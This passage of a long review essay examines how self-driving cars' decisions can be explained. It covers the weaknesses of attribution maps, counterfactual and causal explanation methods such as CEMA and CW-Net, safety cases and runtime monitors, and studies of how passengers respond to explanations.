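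"No better than guessing" describes the worst case among all the models the user cannot rule out, and a particular car's network might do much better. But the problem also occurs outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for one family of very simple formulas, the sign of the score is misleading at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared what the scores implied with how the networks responded when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and similar methods sometimes did better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weaker evidence about a region the size of a pedestrian.

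Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete (ranking every input against every other). At a junction, a red light and the brake lights of the car ahead usually appear together, so two equally accurate networks could rely on different ones. A ranking that stayed the same for both networks would be wrong about one of them. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports a related difficulty in vehicle-routing software. Three attribution methods did almost equally well at finding inputs that changed the decision when disturbed, but highlighted different groups of inputs.

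None of this rules out explanations that come from running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording what the model does. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a 5 per cent change more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Kim and Canny used a rougher version of this method when they blacked out patches of the input.

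### Limits that apply even to true explanations

Even if an explainer gave the true cause of every braking event, it would describe only past events. If a car braked for one pedestrian in daylight, that is little evidence of what it would do for someone in a wheelchair at night.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Leaderboard* roughly how much evidence a general claim needs. They edited a few hundred real camera frames, either removing the pedestrian or making the scene look like night, and compared the paths that driving models planned before and after. Most of their conclusions about a model stabilized within a few dozen frames, but judging whether its response increased with the danger took hundreds. The comparison could also identify a model that was safe only because it planned to drive a short distance, whereas an explanation of a single stop would probably have made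 that model look careful.

Explanations can also arrive too late. At 150 words a minute, a short spoken sentence takes longer than most emergencies:

```
10 words ÷ 2.5 words per second      = 4 seconds
50 km/h ÷ 3.6                        = 13.9 metres per second
13.9 metres per second × 4 seconds   ≈ 56 metres
```

A controller that issues ten commands a second, like the one in Liu and colleagues' car, would issue 40 during that sentence. Patapati and colleagues say a vehicle must react within roughly 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for a quarter of a word. In Tempe, the software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that Elaine Herzberg was in the car's path. That left time for about three words, which can be enough for a warning but rarely for a reason.

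Computing the reason also takes time. Safaei and colleagues' maps each took about a second on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. Running a model 20,000 times in a row would take 20 seconds, even if each run took only a thousandth of a second. A car can announce a planned lane change well in advance, so these delays matter mainly in emergencies, when passengers have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

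A harder problem is that a moving machine partly creates its own inputs. Every steering or braking command changes what the sensors will detect next, whereas a credit score does not alter the next applicant's income. A car that starts 20 metres behind a lorry and travels 2 metres per second faster will be 8 metres behind it after six seconds. If the car then brakes hard, "The lorry was too close" is a true explanation of that command. It even passes the counterfactual test, since the car would not have braked if the gap had been larger. But the gap was small because of the speed the car had kept up over the previous 60 commands, a fault that separate explanations of each command could miss even if all of them were true.

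The Cruise taxi's command to pull over is a real example, because the error came earlier, when the software misclassified the impact.

Tests on recorded video have the same weakness. When Kim and Canny blacked out part of an image, their network predicted a different steering angle, but the test could not show where that angle would have led because the car in the recording kept to its original path. Safaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests on recorded data gave different results from tests in which the model was in control. Tracing a cause back through the loop requires a simulator or a test track, where the altered machine can keep driving.

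### What safety engineers rely on instead

Engineers who must decide whether a machine is safe enough need evidence about all the situations it may meet. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers start with the ways the whole machine could cause harm and derive requirements for each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. These requirements apply within the machine's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to operate. Before deployment, independent testers check the component on separate data that include samples meant to find its limits. If it fails, the developers have to gather more data or revise the requirements.

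No test programme can cover everything a machine will encounter on a public road, so software also checks the machine while it operates. One kind of runtime monitor detects inputs unlike those the model learned from, such as Hodge and colleagues' example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. Engineers decide in advance what the machine should do after such an alert. Another kind checks the machine's actions. Patapati and colleagues designed a car with a separate collision predictor that overrides the main network if contact seems imminent. The predictor works without an explanation of the network's choice.

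The safety case is a documented argument, based on the collected evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It needs approval before deployment, and engineers must maintain it for as long as the machine operates. If monitors record that the machine has violated a requirement, the argument may no longer hold.

These methods also have gaps. Hodge and colleagues report that current safety standards do not adequately address autonomous systems, and that detecting when a machine is operating outside the conditions it was designed for is difficult. But the claims in a safety case cover a whole range of situations, and a failed test can refute them.

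Explanation is more useful once something has failed, because a failed test shows that there is a fault but not where it is. Safaei and colleagues tested this by planting a fault. They trained one copy of a steering network to read the angle from the brightness of a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch's brightness to match the original network's answer. Both copies then agreed with the original equally well, so nobody could have identified the faulty one from its outputs. The maps did distinguish them, giving the patch 3.5 times the weight expected by chance in the faulty copy and 0.7 times in the other.

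But the researchers knew where the patch was, and a similar experiment did not work with networks that mark lanes and drivable road. They call their method a "validation diagnostic rather than a standalone safety certificate", which seems right.

Even Rudin accepts that explanations can expose faults. She describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Such an explanation gives engineers a hypothesis about the fault, but they still have to change the software and test it again, as the incidents after Waymo's school-bus repair show.

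### The defence of post-hoc explanation in medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that such explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that doctors can still benefit from them. It makes the same comparison with people as Ehsan and colleagues, that human experts' stated reasons are often inaccurate too, and others still rely on them. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false.

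Their best evidence comes from studies of how well people perform with explanations. In a study by Senoner and others, radiologists who searched chest X-rays for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the software's answer alone. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow the software when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made people rely too much on software or lowered the accuracy of people and software working together. As a remedy, they suggest that developers could make doctors wait 30 seconds, or form their own judgement, before seeing the software's advice.

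Most of this does not apply to a machine that acts without a human deciding first. The radiologists did better because they could reject a wrong answer, but a robotaxi passenger hears why the car braked after it has already done so. The remedy for over-reliance does not apply either, because it takes 30 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time.

The defence is more convincing for machines that stop and request human help. The remote worker who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was in a position rather like a radiologist's, because the car was stationary and the worker had a question to answer. An explanation that marked the bus's lights on the screen might have helped. Wang and Yin's result might also apply to safety drivers, who need to predict when the software will fail so that they can take over in time.

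The comparison with human experts supports testing at least as much as explanation. Learner drivers must pass a driving test, however well they explain their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues likewise call for effective oversight and for detailed monitoring of medical software after it goes on sale.

They also argue that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject the proposal, but they concede that finding the money would not change the manager's decision. A doctor can weigh such a justification against the other evidence before treating anyone. But an engineer who relies on one to repair a car will remove something that never affected its driving, and the car will make the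 same mistake again.

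## Explanations computed from causes, 2021 to 2026

The most direct way to find a reason that affected a car's driving is to change part of the situation and run the software again, which is called a counterfactual test. Kim and Canny changed patches of a camera image, and Krarup and colleagues changed the steps of a plan. Since 2021, researchers have extended the test to moving traffic, a neural planner in a real car and crashes with several causes.

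### Answers from a planner's own search

IGP2, a motion planner for self-driving cars that Albrecht and colleagues published in 2021, first estimates where every other vehicle is heading, assuming that drivers behave rationally. For instance, a car that cuts in and slows down just before a junction is probably about to turn. The planner then runs many simulations. In each one, it picks a destination and path for every other vehicle, follows a sequence of its own actions such as "continue" or "change left", and scores the result for travel time, comfort and collisions. It chooses the sequence that scores best.

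In *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022), Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues used the record of this search to answer contrastive questions. IGP2 has often already simulated the alternative in the question, whereas Krarup and colleagues had to run their planner again to get it. Gyevnar's team built software, XAVI, that turns the record into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. If the search reached a situation 50 times and the car changed lanes to the left in 40 of them, the probability of changing left there is 0.8.

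Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight. XAVI looks up what usually happened when the simulated car went straight and finds the scores that differ most from the chosen plan's. It then identifies the vehicles that affected the outcome and uses a fixed grammar to put the results into a sentence. In one test, it answered that going straight would probably have been slower because the vehicle ahead was likely to move right and then turn off.

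The part after "because" is less reliable. To decide whether a vehicle mattered, XAVI checks whether the car's choice of actions varies with that vehicle's path. This check can't detect the influence of a vehicle with only one predicted path, so if a lorry blocks the lane and is certain to stay there, the explanation of why the car went round it could leave out the lorry. Gyevnar and colleagues suggested removing each vehicle in turn and planning again, but they expected this to take a lot of computing. In another test, the car had to turn right at a junction. When the researchers asked about turning left, one answer was that the car would have missed its goal because another vehicle was probably turning left. In fact, turning left would have taken the car the wrong way whatever the other vehicle did.

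The XAVI paper reports tests in only two traffic scenes, with ten random starts each, and acknowledges that there is no formal proof that XAVI is faithful to IGP2.

### Replaying the last few seconds

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the search record with fresh simulations. Their method, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate how a scene might continue. It has four steps:

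1. Roll the scene back to a point before the action in question, between two and five seconds earlier.
2. Simulate 100 ways in which the scene could have continued, with other vehicles taking different paths.
3. Measure which factors go with the action. Most are yes-or-no statements about a vehicle, such as "it is slowing down" or "it is slower than us".
4. Pass the highest-ranked factors to SimpleNLG, a program that builds a grammatical sentence from parts such as a subject and a verb.

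The third step follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out a cause by imagining worlds close to the real one and noticing which factor tends to accompany the outcome.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A car slows down behind a cyclist while a bus approaches in the other lane. To keep the sums simple, the software runs 200 simulations, half with the cyclist and half without, and it also includes the bus in half of them. (CEMA itself varies what other road users do, not whether they are there.)

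| Factor | Car slows when it is present | Car slows when it is absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 92 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 81 points |
| Bus | 53 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 3 points |

With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce the three points for the bus, but not the 81 for the cyclist. A fair explanation would be "The car slowed because of the cyclist. Without the cyclist, it would probably have kept its speed." The word "probably" is needed because the car slowed for some other reason in 11 worlds. To handle many factors at once, CEMA fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each factor by how well it predicts the action.

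CEMA also looks for the purpose of an action, by comparing the average scores of the worlds where the car took it with those where it did not. Gyevnar and colleagues borrow this comparison from randomised trials, but a planner doesn't choose its actions at random. In the invented example, the car kept its speed in 97 worlds, only eight of which contained the cyclist. If it hit the cyclist in two of those eight and never had a collision when it slowed, the collision rate without slowing would be about 2 per cent across all 97 worlds, but 25 per cent across the eight with a cyclist. The simple average could make avoiding a collision look like a minor reason for slowing, when it was probably the main one.

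Some factors have a similar problem. In one test conversation, CEMA explained that the car changed lanes to save time, and that this would save time "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." If the car had stayed in its lane, it would have had to match that vehicle's speed, so the difference in speed is partly a result of the lane change. The next answer was that vehicle 1 would slow down and turn right, which doesn't depend on what the car did.

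CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four traffic scenes tested. When the researchers enlarged one scene to 20 vehicles, which gave 180 factors, CEMA still found the same main causes, usually with far fewer than 100 simulations. However, the experts were IGP2's own developers. The researchers also wrote each question in code by hand, so the tests did not cover the vague questions that passengers ask. In a survey, people rated CEMA's sentences at least as highly as the best human-written ones from the HEADD collection, which is evidence that CEMA's sentences are plausible.

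### A neural planner that has to use named concepts

Unlike IGP2's actions and scores, a neural planner's intermediate results do not have names that people can read. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to supply such names. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

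CW-Net sits in the middle of an existing planner and classifies each scene by concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the last part of the planner must then use those concepts to calculate the car's path, and a display shows them as the car drives. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples and to imitate the original planner. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving ability differs from that of leading planners by less than 1 per cent. Tomov co-wrote the CW-Net paper and works for Motional, the robotaxi company that provided the car.

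Rudin objected that a second model built to imitate a black box must sometimes be wrong about it. This objection is weaker when the planner containing CW-Net drives the car, because CW-Net's concepts are then part of the calculation being explained.

The claim that CW-Net is causally faithful rests mainly on this design. If the path depends on the concepts, they cannot be an explanation added afterwards. But the design does not guarantee that a concept matches its label, or that the displayed concept was the one that changed the path. Checking whether it was would require changing that concept alone and recalculating the path.

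On a private test track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net instead indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out the driver's explanation and made CW-Net's more credible, though it did not prove it. If CW-Net was right, "The car stopped because its planner registered a stopped vehicle that wasn't there" would accurately describe the planner's mistake.

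In another test, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts suggested otherwise. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system stopped the car. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and Tomov says later analysis justified this caution.

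Without the cyclist, the car would presumably have driven on, so a removal test on the whole car would correctly identify the cyclist as the cause of the stop. But it would not show that the planner had failed and the backup had worked. To find that out, someone would have to switch off the backup in a simulator or look inside the planner, as CW-Net does.

MIT News reports that safety drivers predicted the car's behaviour more accurately with CW-Net's explanations. In larger online studies, non-experts who saw real driving situations from Las Vegas also made significantly better predictions. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain but doesn't measure its size. Accurate prediction is a better measure than satisfaction because it can expose a driver's false belief about the car, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument neither measure establishes faithfulness.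 The planner was an earlier experimental version with known gaps, so there was probably more for the explanations to reveal than there would be with a finished planner.

### Counterfactuals from a behaviour tree

Many robots choose actions with a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that people design. The software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, from the top of the tree down through its branches. Each part that receives the tick reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence runs its parts in order until one fails. A fallback tries its parts in order until one works. This invented tree controls a delivery robot:

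```
FALLBACK
   SEQUENCE
      Check:  is a person in the way?
      Action: wait
   Action: drive on
```

If a person is in the way, the check succeeds and the robot waits. If not, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback tries "drive on" next.

An engineer can read such a tree, but a passer-by probably can't. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that answers contrastive questions about it. The robot records every change in its variables and the result of each part of the tree that runs. The software combines the tree with a human-written description of which variables affect which. To answer a question, it restores the recorded situation, changes one variable at a time to each of its other possible values, and works out what the robot would have done. If no single change leads to the alternative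 action in the question, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit, and stops at the smallest size that works.

Their main example is a robot that runs a memory exercise and stops after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why it ended the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. The software can answer that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the level was 0.8, and the software can trace the cause back through earlier ticks. Such follow-up questions could help with the car that brakes hard because it has kept up too much speed, since they lead from the last command to earlier ones.

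Every answer passes the counterfactual test within the software's model, but some answers explain almost nothing. When the researchers asked why a check had run, the answers were that the sequence above it had run and that the fallback above that had run. The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same result, which isn't true of a gripper that sometimes slips. Love and colleagues report that, within these limits, the method explained decisions more correctly and quickly than a language model.

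### When either of two causes is enough

A car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. The table shows what the car would do in each version of the scene.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stops |
| no | yes | stops |
| yes | no | stops |
| no | no | drives on |

Suppose a car stops when a light is red and a pedestrian is present, and either alone would have stopped it. A test that changes one thing at a time identifies neither as a cause, just as Kim and Canny's test would miss two lane markings that were each enough to keep a car straight. The search by Love and colleagues would go on to test pairs and find the two causes together. A method like CEMA would detect both because it varies many things at once. If the light is red in half the simulated worlds and the pedestrian is independently present in half, the car stops in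 every world with a red light and in half of those without one.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, treat such cases with two definitions from the mathematical theory of actual causality:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of elements that produces the outcome even when everything else is gone, and from which nothing can be left out.
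- A necessary explanation is a set of elements whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome, and again nothing can be left out.

At the crossing, the red light alone and the pedestrian alone are each a sufficient explanation. The only necessary explanation, in the technical sense, is the two together, although neither was necessary in the everyday sense. A plain version would be "The red light was enough to stop the car, and so was the pedestrian. The car would have driven on only if both had been absent."

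The theory also gives each element a degree of responsibility, which is one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. The light and the pedestrian each have a responsibility of one half. If the light had been green from the start, the pedestrian's responsibility would be one.

The two kinds of explanation have different uses. An engineer who wants to reproduce a rare crash needs a sufficient set, and can vary everything outside it to generate more test cases. To prevent the crash, the engineer needs a necessary set. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) points out that different sets of obstacles may each be enough to cause the same failure, so removing one set may not prevent it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers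 only sufficient sets.

Yaacov and colleagues studied simulated cars steered by neural controllers along tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause one crash, and so were obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 could take its place, but removing both did.

With 19 obstacles, there are more than half a million possible sets to remove. The researchers' program first simulates 50 random removals and uses the ones that change the outcome to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any whose removal made no difference. If removing some set of obstacles prevents the crash, the program always finds a valid answer, because a poor ranking only makes the search longer.

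They compared it with a search that tries each obstacle alone, then every pair, and so on. Their program needed fewer simulation runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, but the reduction varied widely. It cut the runs from 161 to 52 on one track with 15 obstacles, from 3,169 to 2,305 on another with 19, and only from 340 to 324 on a curved track in the more realistic simulator.

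The researchers also used necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would avoid the crash, moving only the obstacles in the set. With 400 simulation runs per crash, this always worked in the simpler simulator, but so did moving obstacles at random. In the more realistic one, it succeeded more often than random changes or an earlier method called DeCaF, though not every time. Its main advantage was that the repaired scenes stayed closer to the original in nearly every setting. The program outputs a list of obstacles, which someone would still have to turn into a sentence for a layperson.

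### What these answers depend on

Apart from CW-Net, all of these methods use a model of the world to calculate what would have happened, so their answers can be only as accurate as the model. In IGP2's simulations, the other vehicles follow paths that the planner fixes in advance, so they don't react to the car. "If we had gone straight, we would have hit vehicle 1" could be false on a real road, where the other driver might have braked.

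The causes CEMA identified changed little when the researchers made the predictions of other vehicles less accurate. But they did this by raising the probability of unlikely paths, and IGP2 predicts at most three paths for each vehicle, so the simulations never include a driver who does something else. In the study by Yaacov and colleagues, the obstacles do not move and the same scene always ends the same way. In traffic, the same scene might end differently from run to run, and each removal would then need many runs instead of one.

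Many simulations also start from a list of recognised objects rather than camera images, so, like comparisons of plans, they cannot reveal perception errors. Researchers can instead remove an object from the camera images, as some do to test the written reasons that newer driving models generate.

A search can find only the causes that someone has listed. If the list for the Tempe crash contained only objects on the road, the necessary explanation would be Elaine Herzberg, because removing her would prevent the crash. Yaacov and colleagues avoid this kind of answer by not letting their program remove the obstacle that the car hit. The causes that Uber's engineers could fix were rules in the software, and removing objects from the scene does not test those rules. The Cruise taxi's software never tracked the woman under the car, so a list built from tracked objects would not include her.

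Even a complete list can be too coarse, because Love and colleagues' software tests a continuous quantity in steps. If the steps were 0.1 apart, the software would give the same answer, "would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower", whether the robot's actual limit was 0.7 or 0.79.

Computing time limits who can use an answer. The number of combinations in Love and colleagues' search rises steeply with the number of variables that have to change together:

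```
50 variables, 3 other values each
one change:      50 × 3        =     150 tests
two changes:     1,225 × 3²    =  11,025 tests
three changes:   19,600 × 3³   = 529,200 tests
```

Their software ran in real time because each test was quick and the search usually stopped early. Driving simulations take longer. On the track where Yaacov and colleagues' program needed 2,305 runs to find an explanation, their repair method took about 11 minutes for 400 runs. At that speed, the explanation alone would take about an hour. An investigator or an engineer trying to prevent a rare crash can wait that long, but a passenger who asks why the car has just stopped needs an answer in seconds. For now, that means running fewer simulations, testing fewer possible causes or using a planner that records its own search.

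## Studies of passengers and other listeners, 2014 to 2026

A passenger who gets a true answer within seconds may still misunderstand it, or trust the car too much because of it. Researchers have studied these effects mostly with driving simulators and short videos. The results depend a good deal on whether the researchers asked people how they felt about the car or tested what people could do.

### What to say and when

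In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated 12-kilometre course in a car that braked by itself to avoid collisions. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

Drivers who heard a reason gave the car higher ratings for qualities such as "helpful" and "reliable". Those who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suspect that announcing the action alone encouraged people to leave the driving to the car, although it controlled only the brakes. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because the full message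 was too much to take in just before an emergency stop.

The driving result is fairly weak. Each group had only 16 people, and of six measures of safe driving, only running over the road edge differed between groups. "Obstacle ahead" on its own was no better than silence on that measure, so the reason helped only when the car also announced its action. The students were also steering, unlike robotaxi passengers.

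In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each of 32 people took four drives with three surprises in each, such as a police car or a change of route. On one drive the car gave no reasons. On another it gave a reason seven seconds before acting, on another within a second after acting, and on another it gave a reason in advance and then asked for permission.

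Du and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car most when it gave its reason before acting. Reasons given afterwards brought no such gain, and when the two timings were averaged, explanations did not raise trust. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly. The car seemed less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it announced its action. Some of the difference in trust could come from the events on each drive, because the car met an oversized vehicle on the drive with advance reasons and an abruptly stopped truck on the drive with later ones.

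Timing might still explain why earlier results conflicted. According to Du and colleagues, studies in which the car explained its actions beforehand found gains in trust, while Körber and colleagues found none when the car explained itself after asking the driver to take over. Körber's participants felt they understood the system better, so a late explanation may be worth giving even if it doesn't raise trust.

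A car can announce a new route seven seconds ahead, but it can't always give that much notice before braking. In the invented braking log, the car braked half a second after it first detected the pedestrian. A reason given in advance is also a forecast, so it can turn out to be false. A car could announce "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." and then drive on because the emergency vehicle had turned off.

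### Explaining a car by its purpose

An explanation can give an action's purpose, as in "The car stopped to let the pedestrians cross", or what led to it, as in "The car stopped because pedestrians were crossing". Psychologists call the second kind mechanistic. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) studied which kind people give and which they like to receive. The study produced the HEADD collection, whose best sentences the CEMA researchers had used for comparison.

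In the first stage, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above, seven each out of 14 scenarios. The researchers told them where a blue car was heading, and told half of them that it was self-driving. Participants then answered four questions about each scenario in their own words:

- What did the car do?
- Why did it take these actions over different ones to reach its goal?
- How did the scene influence it?
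- What changes to the scene would make it act differently?

The first stage produced 1,347 usable answers. In the second stage, 382 other people rated the 986 answers that were not plain descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single quality score.

Answers to the purpose and influence questions scored about equally well, and slightly higher than answers about changes to the scene. In one scenario, the car turned a corner and stopped at a crossing. An answer that it did so "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" averaged 4.8 out of 5, and an answer about the influence of two waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn averaged 4.78.

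People showed no clear preference for purpose over mechanism when the researchers compared answers to the different questions. But 73 per cent of the answers mixed at least two kinds of explanation. Whichever question a writer had answered, the answer tended to score higher if raters thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was the best predictor of quality among the features studied, although the correlation was only about 0.3. Raters who liked an answer may also have given it higher ratings on every scale.

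The lower scores for counterfactual answers are weak evidence against counterfactual explanations, because writers had to describe any change that would alter the car's actions, while raters judged the answers as explanations of what the car had actually done. A low score was to be expected for an answer such as "The car could have just kept going maybe hitting the people walking", which scored 2.13.

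People also attributed purposes to the car when asked only for a description. Gyevnar and colleagues searched the 361 plain descriptions for phrases such as "in order to" and counted references to goals or intentions in 138 of them (38 per cent). That count is probably too high, because the most common phrase was a form of "wait to", and "waited for pedestrians to cross" may mean only that the car stood still until they had crossed.

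Raters found as much purpose in answers about a "self-driving car" as in answers about a "car". But the rating questionnaire described every car as self-driving, so the study cannot establish whether listeners would judge the same sentence differently if it were about a human driver.

### When the car has no such purpose

The people who wrote these answers saw how the car moved but not its software, which may not represent the goal they described. IGP2 scores its plans for travel time and collisions, so "It changed lanes to save time" can be true of that planner. A network trained to copy human steering may contain no such score, even if it reliably avoids pedestrians. For such a network, "The car stopped to protect the pedestrian" might describe what the stop achieved or what the engineers intended, but not how the software produced it.

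An onlooker can also infer the wrong purpose. Uber's car in Tempe was slowing for a turn, but an onlooker might have thought it was slowing to avoid Elaine Herzberg.

Gyevnar and colleagues defend describing a complex system in terms of purposes as a convenient way to think about it. Knowing a system's goal can help people make predictions that a list of events does not support. For example, a car heading for a destination will presumably take another route if a road is closed. This defence is good as long as the car behaves as if it had the goal. Someone who believes that a car "wants to protect pedestrians" will expect it to allow for them everywhere, but Uber's software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might mean to cross.

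They also warn that a company could draw attention away from its designers after a crash by attributing purposes to the car. One remedy is to attribute the purpose to people, as in "The company designed the car to stop for pedestrians, and the software detected one in its path." An investigator could also check the log to see whether the software detected a pedestrian.

### Wrong reasons from a car that drives well

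Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of explanation errors separately from the effect of bad driving. Each of 232 people watched nine simulated drives in three versions. The car drove identically and correctly in all three, and only the explanation, given by a voice and a dashboard display, changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version replaced the pedestrian with a cyclist, and the third also got the action wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

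| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Confidence in the driving fell by more than two points, although the driving had not changed. Among explanations that described the wrong action, confidence was even lower when that action would have caused a crash.

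Kaufman and colleagues were surprised by the fall in confidence, but it may be reasonable. If a car reports a cyclist where everyone can see a pedestrian, its perception system may have a fault that will matter on another occasion. The error is evidence about the driving software if the explainer reads the planner's own list of objects. But if a separate network writes the reason from the video, the driving software may have classified the pedestrian correctly.

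The design made the errors easy to notice because people saw each drive three times and had a clear view of the road. Most participants were also young, with an average age under 24. Their general trust in self-driving cars had not fallen by the end of the experiment, though they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

Passengers can penalize only the errors they notice, so a false but credible reason, such as the one about the parked van, would probably satisfy them. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended not to notice when explanations were wrong and to believe the system anyway. In Du's experiment, giving reasons in advance raised trust in the car without improving its driving, although it drove sensibly and may have deserved the trust.

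Earlier research cited by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that explanations do little for trust when the car visibly drives poorly. Findings are mixed on whether explanations make people rely on a system too much. The risk of over-reliance is probably greatest with a car that drives well except for a rare fault, since its passengers will see no mistakes and hear only convincing reasons.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

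Trust is useful to a passenger only if it matches what the car can do. Someone who trusts a car appropriately should be able to predict, at least roughly, which situations it can handle. Researchers can test this by pausing a video of a new situation and asking what the car will do next, but most studies of explanations have asked participants for their opinions instead.

In *Why Not Explain?*, 101 people assessed driving events after receiving different types of explanation. Explanations that named causes improved their understanding and task performance but did not directly improve trust.

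| Study | Liking | Trust | Performance on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues, 64 people | Reasons raised acceptance of the car, but action and reason together felt worst | Only as part of the acceptance score | Fewest road-edge errors with action and reason together |
| Du and colleagues, 32 people | Higher with advance reasons | Higher with advance reasons | Not measured |
| Gyevnar and colleagues, 382 raters | Slightly higher for purpose and mechanism than for counterfactuals | Little difference | Not measured |
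| Kaufman and colleagues, 232 people | Much lower with wrong explanations | Lower with wrong explanations | Not measured |
| *Why Not Explain?*, 101 people | Not a main result | No direct improvement | Better with causal explanations |

Even the trust column combines different measures. Du's participants rated the car's competence and reliability. Gyevnar's raters judged whether a sentence helped them decide when and when not to trust the car. That is closer to what a passenger needs, but it is still an opinion, and nobody checked whether the raters' decisions would have been right.

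An explanation can be useful even if it improves understanding without increasing trust. A passenger who understands a car better may have found a good reason to trust it less, like the safety driver in the CW-Net tests who became more cautious around a cyclist.

Which explanations people like may also depend on how complicated the machine is. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with counterfactuals, such as that someone would have been under the limit if they had drunk three units, than with statements of the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues add that counterfactuals have helped people predict what such programs will decide. They leave open whether explaining a car's actions by their purpose helps people predict what the car will do.

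### What people want to ask robots

These experiments tested explanations that researchers had chosen to provide. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, instead asked 100 people what they would want to ask a household robot. Participants watched videos of robots doing jobs such as cooking or folding clothes, and read reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote 1,893 usable questions and rated the importance of each. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories, including these five:

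| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" |
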